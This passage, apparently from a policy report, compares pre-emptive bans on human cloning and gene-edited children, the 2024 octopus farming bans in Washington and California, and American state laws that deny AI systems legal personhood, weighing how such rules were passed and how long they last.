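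China then changed its law. Its Civil Code, in effect since 2021, requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to obey the law and respect human health and ethics. An amendment to the criminal code, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Offenders face up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases. National ethics guidelines issued in 2024 again ruled out clinical use of germline editing.

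For 15 years the original rule had plainly prohibited what He did, but it failed to stop him, mainly because enforcement was weak. Publicity probably deterred others more than the rule had. Scientists around the world condemned He. In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov, who had proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called the idea premature.

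### Companies and a proposed ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on using heritable editing to have children. They were the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies. They argued that the technique was unsafe and that few patients needed it, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

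These organisations' members develop gene therapies for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business. As incumbents, they gain from the ban, much as advanced armies gained from a ban on lasers that threatened their own soldiers' eyes. This helps to explain why an industry body would ask for a prohibition, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Other companies want to edit embryos. Manhattan Genomics, an American start-up, said in 2025 that it aimed to correct disease genes. Another, Preventive, raised about $30 million that year from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It says it is starting with laboratory research into safety. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates because the American rider blocks clinical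 trials.

These bans therefore obstruct well-funded firms for the first time. The rider can stop them from starting a trial in the United States, but not from doing preparatory research there or moving abroad. A treaty could address moves abroad, but the Oviedo Convention does not bind the Emirates or the United States.

### Whom the bans protect

Suppose a clinic clones a widow's late husband at her request, and she gives birth to a boy, Daniel. The cloning process leaves Daniel with a weak heart, and he will probably die at 50, but he is glad to be alive. A ban on cloning would have prevented his heart condition only by preventing his birth, so it arguably would not have protected him.

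But Daniel could not have had a healthy heart instead. Without cloning, the widow might have had a child with another man, or no child, but Daniel would never have existed. If his life is worth living, it is hard to see how the clinic harmed him or how the ban would have helped him. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), because different people would exist depending on which choice was made.

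The problem weakens the claim that cloned children have an interest in having random genes, because Daniel can exist only with a copy of another man's genes. A law that prevented the creation of digital minds would face the same problem.

Defenders of a ban can answer that some clones would be much worse off than Daniel. Researchers in Shanghai reported in 2018 that they had transferred 181 embryos cloned from adult monkey cells into 42 surrogate mothers. Only two infants were born, and both soon died. If a human clone would live briefly and in pain, a ban would spare someone a life not worth living. This argument is strong while cloning is so dangerous, but it weakens as the technique improves, and it can justify banning the creation of people like Daniel only while the risk of a terrible life remains high.

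Parfit responded that an act can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody in particular. If the widow could have had a healthy child by another method, she had reason to do so, although that child would not have been Daniel. On this view, she has a duty to bring about the better of the two lives, but she does not owe it to either child. The same reasoning supports a moratorium, because parents who wait for a safer technique will have different, healthier children. This reasoning does not apply when the alternative is to have no child. The Council of Europe's objection to treating children as instruments might still apply in that case, since it does not depend on the child being worse off. But if Daniel does not mind why his mother wanted him, it is unclear who has a complaint.

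A ban can also protect people whose existence does not depend on it. Women would have to undergo hormone treatment and a minor operation to provide the many eggs that cloning needs, and surrogates would face many failed pregnancies. The UN declaration asks states to prevent the exploitation of women in the life sciences. Article 13 arose from a fear of designed groups of people, which is largely a fear about what would happen to everyone else. These reasons avoid the non-identity problem, but a ban based only on them would not be for the child's sake.

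Gene editing differs from cloning when a doctor edits an embryo that the parents would have used anyway. Most philosophers think that the same child would have existed without the edit, so a mistake harms that child as a careless operation would. But if the parents would never have made that embryo without the offer of editing, as may be true of some couples in He's trial, banning the whole procedure would have prevented the child's existence, as with cloning.

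The British government did not have to choose between these arguments in 2001. The minister who introduced the emergency bill in the Lords called cloning unsafe and unethical, but did not say who would be treated unfairly. In the Commons, the MP Andy King doubted that any member present would say "I am in favour of human cloning".

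## Bans on octopus farming before farms opened

In 2024 the US states of Washington and California banned octopus farming, although neither had an octopus farm and nobody had opened a large one anywhere. Like the bans on cloning, these laws prevent the birth of the beings they are meant to protect. This serves the octopuses' interests only if life on a farm would be worse than no life at all. Supporters think it would be. They expect octopuses, which are solitary, to fight in crowded tanks, and they say nobody knows a humane way to slaughter them.

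### The plan for Gran Canaria

Fishers catch wild octopuses with traps and nets, which makes a large haul difficult, so companies have tried to breed them. The main obstacle is that newly hatched octopuses usually die in captivity. According to The Fish Site's *Nueva Pescanova withdraws Las Palmas octopus farm plan*, the Spanish seafood company Nueva Pescanova announced in 2019 that common octopuses born in its tanks had bred. SeafoodSource's *Nueva Pescanova withdraws plans for world's first commercial octopus farm* reports that the company went on to raise five generations.

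In May 2021 the port authority of Las Palmas, on the Spanish island of Gran Canaria, opened a file on Nueva Pescanova's proposal for a commercial octopus farm. The company aimed to produce 3,000 tonnes a year, or up to a million octopuses, as Pilar (2026) reports in *Nueva Pescanova abandona el polémico proyecto para crear la primera granja*. It promised to invest €65 million and create 300 jobs, half of them indirect, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Nueva Pescanova withdraws plans for the world's first octopus farm*.

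Campaigners sometimes made the threat sound more remote than it was. In February 2023, Compassion in World Farming (2023) told its supporters that nobody had yet raised an octopus from juvenile to adult in captivity. By the company's account, it had done so years earlier.

### How the Birch review graded the evidence

In 2021 the British government was preparing a law on animal sentience, because a European Union rule on the subject had stopped applying after Brexit. Its bill covered only vertebrates, and it needed to know whether octopuses can suffer too. It commissioned a team at the London School of Economics, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, to examine the evidence for cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, and for decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps.

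The team drew on more than 300 studies and looked for eight signs of sentience:

1. The animal has receptors that detect damage to its body.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Nerves connect the receptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change how it responds to injury.
5. It weighs avoiding harm against getting something it wants.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending the injured spot.
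7. It learns new associations with harm, beyond becoming more or less sensitive to it.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic.

The biologist Robyn Crook had recently tested the eighth sign. She injected dilute acid into an octopus's arm and confined the animal to a chamber it had previously liked. Afterwards it avoided that chamber. If she then numbed the arm while the octopus was in a different chamber, it came to prefer that one. Octopuses injected with salt water instead of acid showed no such preference. A reflex that pulls the arm away does not easily explain why the animal later chooses the place where the pain stopped.

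The team rated its confidence in each sign from very low to very high, depending on how good the studies were. It called the evidence "very strong" if it had high or very high confidence in at least seven signs, "strong" for five or six, and "substantial" for three or four. Octopuses reached seven, missing only the fifth sign, where the team had medium confidence. True crabs reached five. Squid and cuttlefish scored lower than octopuses, partly because scientists had studied them less.

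The review recommended that the law treat every cephalopod and decapod as sentient, even species that hardly anyone had studied. This follows the precautionary principle Birch proposed in 2017. The team also concluded that high-welfare octopus farming was impossible, and suggested that the government could consider banning imports of farmed octopus.

### The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022

The government added both groups to its bill in November 2021, and the bill became law the following April. The Act creates a standing Animal Sentience Committee, which can examine any government policy and report on whether ministers paid "all due regard" to the ways it might harm animals' welfare. The responsible minister must respond in Parliament within three months but does not have to change the policy. The Act does not prohibit any treatment of octopuses. Ministers can extend it to other invertebrates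 by regulation, so if researchers found good evidence of sentience in insects, ministers could include them without a new Act.

When the government added octopuses and crabs, it did not ban farming or imports, and it assured the fishing and restaurant trades that the change would not affect them. But campaigners in America soon cited both the review and the Act. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1153* (2024) records testimony that British law recognised octopuses as sentient. In *Lawmakers consider banning octopus farms in Washington*, by the Seattle television station Q13 Fox, a campaigner repeated the review's conclusion about high-welfare farming.

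### Washington and California

Washington's ban was purely pre-emptive, because nobody was running or proposing an octopus farm there. California had no octopus farms either, but campaigners proposed a ban to its legislators after hearing about the farm planned for Gran Canaria. The votes are reported in the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report HB 1153* (2024) and, for California, FastDemocracy's *Octopus* (2024).

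| | Washington, HB 1153 | California, AB 3162 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Strom Peterson | Steve Bennett and Laura Friedman |
| Vote in the lower house | 70 to 27 | 51 to 10, then 59 to 10 on the amended bill |
| Vote in the Senate | 29 to 20 | 36 to 0 |
| Signed | 13 March 2024 | 27 September 2024 |
| Ban on farming | All octopus farming | Farming for human consumption |
| Ban on sales | None | Businesses may not sell, possess or transport farmed octopus |

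The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3162* (2024) includes the reasons for the ban in the law itself, declaring that octopuses are "conscious, sentient beings" capable of pain, stress, fear, pleasure and "social bonds". This is more confident than the British review, which graded the evidence and left some room for doubt. The mention of social bonds also fits poorly with a later finding, which calls octopuses asocial and solitary and cites the review for the claim that they can become aggressive in confinement.

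A violation in California is a misdemeanour, generally punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, six months in jail or both, according to the California Assembly Committee on Water, Parks, and Wildlife's *AB 3162* (2024). An early draft banned only "knowingly" selling farmed octopus. The legislature removed that word from the final law, but the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bill to ban octopus farming in California* described the law as still limited to knowing sales.

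Supporters in both states added environmental arguments to the welfare ones. Octopuses eat other sea animals and, according to California's findings, need about three times their own weight in feed, so farming them would further deplete fish stocks. The findings also mention nitrogen and phosphorus waste. In Washington, witnesses recalled that a salmon farm's net pens had collapsed in 2017, releasing large numbers of Atlantic salmon into the sea. These arguments gave legislators who were unsure about octopus minds another reason to vote for a ban.

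But the environmental case doesn't explain why the states singled out octopuses. Farmed salmon and trout also eat fish and produce waste, and people in Washington still raise both. Octopuses were different because witnesses thought them especially intelligent and ill-suited to captivity, and because nobody in the state was farming them.

### Bills that stalled

Peterson returned with a bill to ban sales of farmed octopus in Washington. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1608* (2025) aimed at "eliminating the economic market for farmed octopus" and proposed a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. In January 2026 all six Democrats on the House agriculture committee backed it, but none of the five Republicans did. One of the Republicans, Tom Dent, had supported the farming ban in committee three years earlier. *Washington may ban sales of farmed octopus* (Cornfield, 2026) reports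 that he agreed octopuses were intelligent but said colleagues had "some serious concerns". The bill died in March without a floor vote (BillTrack50, *WA HB1608*, 2025).

Hawaii was the only state with something like an octopus farm, a facility called Kanaloa that was open to visitors. Its owners said they did not raise octopuses for food, and state officials had ordered the facility to stop keeping octopuses without a permit. A bill to ban octopus farming in the state failed, even though it exempted research. One version, in Hawaii State Legislature's *H.B. No. 365* (2025), would have taken effect on 1 July 3000, a placeholder date that legislators there use to keep a bill under negotiation. In April 2026 a Senate committee voted three to one for a weaker measure, Hawaii State Legislature's *S.R. No. 125* (2026), which would only ask a state agency to ban commercial octopus farming by rule.

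Senators Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2024 to ban octopus farming and imports of farmed octopus. More than 100 scientists endorsed it in a letter to *Science*, but it stalled in committee. The senators tried again in June 2025 with *S. 1947* (U.S. Senate, 2025). A year later, Congress Docket still listed no action on that bill after its referral to committee (*OCTOPUS Act of 2025*, 2025). Legislators have also proposed bans in at least five other American states and in Chile, Mexico and Spain.

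### How the Gran Canaria project ended

Spain had not banned octopus farming when Nueva Pescanova withdrew its application for a farm in the Canary Islands in July 2026. The company needed a concession from the port and environmental permits from the islands' government, which had decided that the farm might affect its surroundings enough to require a full environmental assessment. Libertad Digital's *Nueva Pescanova retira su solicitud para instalar una granja de pulpos* (2026) reports that the company, in a letter to the port authority, blamed the new requirements for making the investment unviable. The company denied that the farm was technically or environmentally unworkable and left open the possibility of building one elsewhere.

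The company's explanation for withdrawing is probably incomplete. SeafoodSource, citing the Spanish newspaper El Diario, reports that the company had missed the deadline to start the environmental assessment and that its application to discharge wastewater had lapsed because it did not submit the documents in time. The port authority accepted the withdrawal on 8 October and said other firms could now use the site, according to Libertad Digital's *Abandonado el proyecto de construcción de la primera granja comercial de pulpos* (2026).

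The Aquatic Life Institute, a campaign group, claims much of the credit. In 2022 it organised a letter to the islands' environmental agency, and in 2023 it published a report on the diseases that octopus farms might spread. In a press release that appears in Ohlemeier's *Plans for World's First Commercial Octopus Farm Have been Abandoned* (2026), the group says the letter and report prompted the government to demand the fuller assessment. That is plausible, since the letter went to the agency concerned, but the only evidence is the group's own account. Rodríguez Corchado (2026), in *La granja de pulpos que prometía 65 millones y 300 empleos huye*, credits pressure from two left-wing parties, Sumar and Podemos, and regrets the lost investment. If campaigners did bring about the assessment, they stopped the farm through ordinary environmental law, without anyone having to decide whether an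 octopus can suffer.

### Whether acting early was easier

Campaigners argue that it is easier to ban an industry before it has workers and lobbyists. Bennett, who sponsored the California bill, called the period before an industry starts "the best time to be doing this kind of legislation", according to LAist's *What's California on the verge of banning now?*. An opinion piece in Common Dreams contrasts octopus farming with the chicken and pig industries, whose lobbies make reform difficult.

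Nobody testified against Washington's ban on octopus farming. California's committee had no opposition to its octopus bill on file, and the state's restaurant association took no position. California's ban on foie gras, the enlarged liver of force-fed ducks and geese, also covers both production and sale. The state passed it in 2004, when a producer was already operating there, and gave producers and sellers until 2012 to stop. They then fought the sales ban in court for about a decade. No one had a comparable reason to delay the octopus law, because no farms had opened.

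But the absence of an industry did not guarantee that a ban would pass. Twenty of Washington's 49 senators voted against the farming ban, although no company had asked them to. In Congress, some lawmakers questioned why a ban was urgent when the country had no octopus farms, according to Sentient Media. Without an industry, a ban has fewer opponents, but lawmakers also have one less reason to act. A legislature can ban an established practice when it has a strong enough reason. Washington outlawed net-pen farming of Atlantic salmon in 2018, while a company was still doing it, after a net pen collapsed the year before.

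A more serious objection is that the octopus bans changed very little. Nobody is known to have wanted to farm octopuses in Washington, and California's ban has not yet stopped any known project.

Supporters reply that bans close markets and deter investors abroad. One campaigner told LAist that if enough places outside Spain refused farmed octopus, the Spanish government might refuse the farm. There is little evidence that this happened. Nueva Pescanova attributed its withdrawal to the permit process, not to American law. The Aquatic Life Institute says investors pulled out at the end of 2024, a few months after California's ban, but credits its own outreach to them. California is also a small part of the market, since Americans eat much less octopus than people in some other countries. A federal import ban would probably matter more, as Duane Morris' *Washington State Enacts World's First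 Legislation to Ban Octopus Farming* points out, but Congress has not passed one.

The bans also let the existing trade continue. Californian law now describes octopuses as conscious animals that feel pain and fear, but restaurants can still serve wild-caught ones. Common Dreams says, without giving evidence, that fishermen support the federal bill because it protects their business, though they would gain from a law that kept out a competitor.

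Octopus farms may still open elsewhere. The Japanese company Nissui and Mexico's national university have both researched octopus farming, and experiments have taken place in China. If any of these efforts succeeds, California's sales ban could for the first time stop sales that someone wants to make. The sales ban would be harder to enforce than the farming ban, because an inspector can see whether a business is breeding octopuses in tanks but would probably need the supplier's records to tell whether a frozen octopus came from a farm or the sea.

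## American state laws that deny AI systems personhood in advance

In 2022 Idaho became the first American state to deny legal personhood to AI systems. Its law denied legal standing to a being that might one day exist, whereas the other laws in this report were meant to protect a being or prevent a harm. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023 and Utah in 2024. By December 2026 legislators in at least seven other states had proposed such laws, though none is known to have passed.

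Legal personhood is different from sentience and from moral status. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that, on the dominant theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Companies, cities and ships are legal persons, though they cannot feel anything. Dogs can feel pain, but American courts have consistently refused to treat animals as legal persons. A legislature can therefore deny an AI system personhood without taking a position on whether it has experiences, though some of the newer bills do take one.

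### A list written for rivers

The laws began as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of nature, whose supporters want courts to treat a river or lake as a legal person so that someone can sue on its behalf. In 2020, after residents of Orange County, Florida, tried to secure rights for two rivers, the state barred local governments from granting legal rights to any part of the natural environment. The ban did not mention AI. Ohio also blocked such local measures, according to Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*.

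Idaho's law denies personhood to AI systems, though its sponsor, the Republican Tammy Nichols, was mainly concerned with farming and natural resources. Nichols told a Senate committee that the agriculture industry had raised the issue because it feared personhood for farm animals. Asked whether the push for nonhuman personhood was causing problems in Idaho, she said there was no such effort in the state and called the bill "proactive". Her example of the danger from AI was a planned brothel in Texas whose robots, she said, were about to get workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this, and the city of Houston had banned the brothel.

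Nichols's first draft denied personhood to "animals", which could have included humans, so she added the word "nonhuman". She also added a sentence to protect the legal status of companies. The bill passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5.

In North Dakota, a group that supported the bill warned of a national and global push to give personhood to bodies of water (NDCAN's *House Bill 1361*). In Utah, activists wanted the law to recognise the Great Salt Lake's right to exist (the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*). The Utah bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, said a constituent had suggested it and that he had laughed at the idea of having to define a person. The bill passed the House 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6, without debate on the Senate floor.

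Utah's law lists eleven kinds of thing that no state body may treat as a person. AI comes first, followed by inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, nonhuman animals and any other nonhuman organism. Tony Rost, director of an organisation called The Harder Problem, pointed out in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026) that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the whole list and Utah's definitions. Washington's bill appeared three months after voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights.

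The drafters of these state laws were mostly thinking about rivers and livestock, and they included AI systems as one item in a list of things denied personhood. Britain's 1876 law similarly covered mice without anyone arguing about them.

### What the laws and bills provide

The three laws in force deal only with legal personhood. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity, including courts, agencies and the legislature itself, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI.

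North Dakota's law, *House Bill No. 1361*, is the weakest. An earlier draft would have denied AI systems personhood and "any right personhood entails". The final version only amends the general definition of "person" in state law to say that the term "does not include" AI. Liebman notes that this definition governs how courts read other statutes but does not forbid anyone to grant AI systems personhood.

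None of these laws states whether an AI system can feel anything, but the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and bar the state from considering them conscious or self-aware. The bill defines AI broadly enough to include any future superintelligence. Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act would make almost the same declaration.

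Rost reports that when someone asked the Ohio sponsor, Thad Claggett, how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that God made humans in his image. No experiment could count against that answer, so lawmakers who base a law on it have no obvious reason to provide for new evidence.

Most of Ohio's bill is about who is liable when AI causes harm. The Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the bill's main effect as outlawing the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it". The owner or user would be responsible, and a developer could be liable for a defective design. The AI system itself could not be liable, and a developer could not escape liability by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained". Courts could pursue a parent company that had set up an underfunded subsidiary to avoid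 paying damages. The bill would also bar AI systems from owning property, running companies and marrying. The marriage ban earned Claggett some mockery on late-night television.

Liability is also the main concern in Kentucky. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator, proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

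| State | What the text does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Leaves AI out of the general definition of "person" | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids state bodies to grant or recognise personhood | In force since May 2024 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
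| Ohio | Would deny personhood, declare AI nonsentient and assign liability | In committee |
| Missouri | Would deny personhood and declare AI non-sentient | Pending in June 2026, according to Rost |
| South Carolina, Washington | Would deny personhood, using Utah's list | Pending in June 2026, according to Rost |
| Tennessee | Included by Rost among bills on AI personhood or consciousness | Pending in June 2026, according to Rost |
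| Kentucky | Would deny personhood and its use as a criminal defence | Proposed in September 2026 |

Legislatures in Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee and Washington normally finish their regular sessions by early summer, so sponsors of any bill that had not passed by then would have to start again. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, may do so. According to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), he said many bills had got stuck in the Senate that year and that he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas.

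In Ohio, the bill went to the House Technology and Innovation Committee, which Claggett himself chairs. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists three hearings, the last in November 2025. A year later, Ford (2026) reported in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* that the committee still had eight AI bills before it and that the state was unlikely to pass any major AI regulation before the end of the year.

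### The case for denying personhood

Supporters' best argument for these laws is that AI personhood could protect the companies that make AI from liability. Suppose a self-driving car is a legal person and runs someone over. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, but the car owns nothing, so the victim would get nothing. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, uses a similar example to argue that personhood could let people and firms "hide behind synthetic fronts". The European Parliament raised the idea of such personhood in 2017, when it suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

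A company is also a legal person, but it is made up of people, and a court can usually trace its decisions to some of them. Chesterman thinks existing law can deal with software by treating it as an extension of whoever uses it. Maynard likewise called AI a man-made tool that "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*).

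AI systems are also easy to copy. Liebman opposes the laws but acknowledges that a programmer might one day create billions of sentient systems with a few keystrokes. If each had a vote, whoever controlled them could decide elections. Legal persons don't need to have the right to vote (companies don't), but a legislature might reasonably want to rule out that risk early.

Another argument for these laws is that courts need a clear answer on personhood. Norm Thurston, a Utah legislator, warned that giving animals the rights of a person would raise difficult questions, such as who would be their guardian. American judges have often said that legislatures, not courts, should decide whether to extend personhood beyond humans. The Idaho and Utah legislatures did decide, as these judges said they should. The Idaho Freedom Foundation added in its analysis of the Idaho bill that property rights include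 the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology.

These are good reasons not to make AI systems legal persons now, and Chesterman agrees that states should not do so yet. But these reasons give weaker support to a permanent ban, and none to a declaration that AI cannot feel. A dog's owner can be liable when the dog bites someone, even though the law also protects the dog from cruelty. Ohio could likewise make owners pay for the harm their AI systems cause without deciding whether those systems are sentient.

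The liability rules are also the part of these bills most likely to cost anyone money. TechNet, a technology trade association, testified against Ohio's bill. It was probably objecting to those rules, since software companies lose nothing when a state denies their products personhood.

The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah appear to have changed nothing for AI so far, since no judge there is known to have been about to grant an AI system personhood. Liebman knows of no court or government that has recognised an AI system as a person, apart from Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017, probably as a publicity stunt, that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen.

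### No date for reconsideration

Rost's main complaint is that none of these laws and bills has a sunset clause or any procedure for reviewing the science. They treat today's AI systems and all future ones alike. Rost does not think any current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but points out that the laws would have the same wording whether they were right or wrong about AI, and would provide no way to correct a mistake.

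Rost suggests two remedies. Oklahoma's bill could have lapsed after ten years unless the legislature renewed it. Alternatively, a law could require legislators to reconsider it if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that scientific understanding of AI minds had materially changed. The second idea looks better because a scientific assessment would give legislators something new to consider, which a deadline does not. The yearly deadline on the gene-editing rider has rarely made Congress reconsider it.

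A later legislature can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote, so Rost's further claim that every such law closes the question "permanently" is too strong. Utah's law applies to the legislature, but the legislature can amend that law too. The more realistic worry is that the laws will stay in place because they burden no one, which gives few people a reason to seek repeal.

Rost fears that the laws could discourage research even though they do not restrict it, and compares them to the Dickey Amendment of 1996. In that amendment, Congress barred the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". It did not ban research on gun violence, but Rost says that institutions took it as a warning, so funding for such research fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years.

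The comparison is weak, and Rost concedes that the mechanism differs. The Dickey Amendment put a condition on the budget of an agency that paid for the research, so its officials had a reason to be cautious. The state laws put no conditions on funding. Much of the research on AI minds also takes place outside the three states, some of it inside AI companies. Idaho's law has been in force since 2022, and the research has continued. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of emotion-like structures in one of its Claude models that influence the model's behavior. The researchers cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. The comparison would be much closer if Congress attached a declaration like Ohio's to the budget of an agency that funds science.

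A mistake could be hard to undo even if research continues. Tait argues in *Not my Precedent* that this is true of mistakes in either direction. If the law wrongly classed an AI system as non-conscious, people could mistreat it freely, and anyone who later wanted to protect a similar system would have to overcome both the precedent and the scientific doubts. If the law wrongly classed it as conscious, society would spend time and effort protecting something that didn't need it, and might give up useful technology. Tait's argument counts equally against granting AI systems protection hastily and against Ohio's declaration. A law like North Dakota's avoids most of this problem because it does not classify AI systems as conscious or non-conscious.

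### The challenge to Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, sued Utah in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) called Utah's law "vague and unconstitutional on its face". The group argued mainly that the legislature had taken away the courts' power to interpret the law and protect legal rights. An obvious reply is that legislatures regularly override judge-made rules.

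The trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 without settling the argument. It found the dispute non-justiciable, meaning not one that a court could properly decide. Rost described the case as still pending in June 2026, which would be accurate only if the group had appealed. No higher court is known to have ruled.

The American lawsuit over laboratory mice in the 1990s failed for a similar reason. A challenge to Utah's law might get further if a judge used the law to reject a claim on behalf of a particular animal or the Great Salt Lake. A similar case about AI is further off, because nobody can yet show that the law has harmed an AI system.

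### Whether the laws would block welfare protections

The law can protect a being that is not a legal person. Idaho requires people to give animals wholesome food, clean water and proper care, and both Idaho and Utah forbid torturing them. In the Utah debate, Thurston argued that animals did not need personhood because the law already protected them. Another legislator, Michael Kennedy, suggested that the state could give the Great Salt Lake some rights without calling it a person. Idaho, North Dakota or Utah could therefore probably forbid cruelty to AI systems without repealing its personhood law, by placing duties on developers and owners and having officials enforce them.

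Utah's definition of personhood leaves some doubt about whether the state could ban cruelty to AI systems. It defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person. The ban would be lawful if that means the whole set of rights, but might conflict with the personhood law if it means any one of them. Liebman argues that cruelty laws do give animals rights, because they impose duties that people owe to animals for the animals' own sake. On that view, the second reading would make Utah's personhood law contradict its existing animal cruelty law. A court would probably avoid the contradiction by choosing the first reading, since the legislature showed no sign of wanting to abolish the protection of animals.

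The laws are a clearer obstacle to lawsuits on an AI system's behalf. Idaho put its rule in the part of its code on parties to civil cases. If no one can sue for an AI system, its protection depends on officials who are willing to act. Britain's 1876 law also relied on officials, and for decades they prosecuted no licensed researcher.

Ohio's bill would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes". A state agency could not then use its existing powers to protect one on the ground that it might suffer, however strong the evidence became. British ministers can extend their country's animal sentience law by regulation, but Ohio's legislators would have to pass a new statute to protect AI systems and accept that the state had been wrong about a matter of fact.

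The bill would still allow companies to take their own precautions. Rost notes that Anthropic describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". A company with that view could limit how people treat its systems in Ohio, because the bill does not require owners to treat AI systems badly.

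## What made early protection possible and what made it last

Passing a rule and keeping it need separate explanations, because a legislature can forbid something nobody wants to do, and the rule may then never be tested. Two of the eight rules compared here forbid things that nobody is yet known to want to do. The other six have come under pressure, with mixed results.

| Rule | Possible at the time? | Who bore the cost | Line drawn | Enforcer | Route for revision | Under pressure |
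|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British law on animal experiments, 1876 | Yes, but rare | Physiologists | Licence for painful experiments on vertebrates; anaesthetic unless certified otherwise | Home Secretary and inspectors | Act of Parliament | Experiments rose from 481 to 5.6 million a year; the main exception became the norm |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Bombs in orbit, probably; contaminating Mars, no | The superpowers, then space agencies | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit; no "harmful contamination" | Each state; COSPAR's limits are voluntary | Treaty amendment; COSPAR updates its own limits | No known bomb in orbit; agencies mostly complied, but NASA is changing its Mars rules |
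| Pause on recombinant DNA, 1974, and guidelines, 1976 | Yes, in a few laboratories | Molecular biologists | Listed experiments, then levels of containment | NIH, through grants | None at first; a public procedure from 1978 | A few breaches; NIH lifted most limits by 1982 |
| 14-day embryo limit, 1990 | No | Embryo researchers, from about 2016 | 14 days or the primitive streak | HFEA | Act of Parliament | Held, while official bodies seek 28 or 30 days |
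| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes, as prototypes | Armies and manufacturers | Weapons designed to blind the naked eye permanently | No inspector | Treaty review conferences | The Pentagon cancelled a weapon; no well-established breach |
| Bans on cloning and gene-edited children, from the 1990s | No | Researchers, lately start-ups | Usually, no cloned or edited embryo in a womb | Regulators and courts; in the United States, the FDA's budget | Varies from periodic review to yearly renewal | No known human clone; three edited children in China |
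| State laws denying AI personhood, from 2022 | In law, yes, but no judge was known to be considering it | Nobody so far | No legal personhood for AI | Courts and state bodies | Ordinary repeal | Untested |
| Octopus farming bans, 2024 | Breeding, yes; no commercial farm | Nobody in those states | No farming; in California, no sales either | State officials | Ordinary repeal | Untested |

### The years before a rule matters

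Four of these rules forbade things people could already do, so compliance was tested from the start. They were the rules on animal experiments, recombinant DNA, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit, though the last was only probably feasible at the time. Under most of the other rules, people gave up nothing by complying until the forbidden act became feasible.

The embryo limit became law in 1990, 26 years before it began to matter in practice in 2016, or 29 years if the better marker is 2019, when monkey embryos survived in a dish until day 20. The Oviedo Convention opened for signature in 1997, 15 years before scientists described CRISPR editing and 21 years before He Jiankui announced the edited twins. China's own rule of 2003 came nine years before CRISPR and 15 before the twins. The ban on contaminating Mars came only four years before Soviet probes reached the planet's surface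 in 1971. The European protocol against human cloning is 28 years old, and no one is known to have cloned a human.

These rules fared much the same while nobody could break them, but differently once people could. Embryologists stopped their cultures at day 12 or 13, before the 14-day limit, but within seven months some were discussing a 28-day limit. NASA baked its Viking landers to sterilize them. In China, He Jiankui ignored the rule against implanting gene-edited embryos.

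A long wait is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will obey a law. The laser ban had no wait and has lasted 31 years. Time probably helps only if somebody uses it to build up enforcement. By 2016 the HFEA had spent about 25 years licensing and inspecting laboratories, whereas enforcement in China was still weak.

### What helped the rules pass

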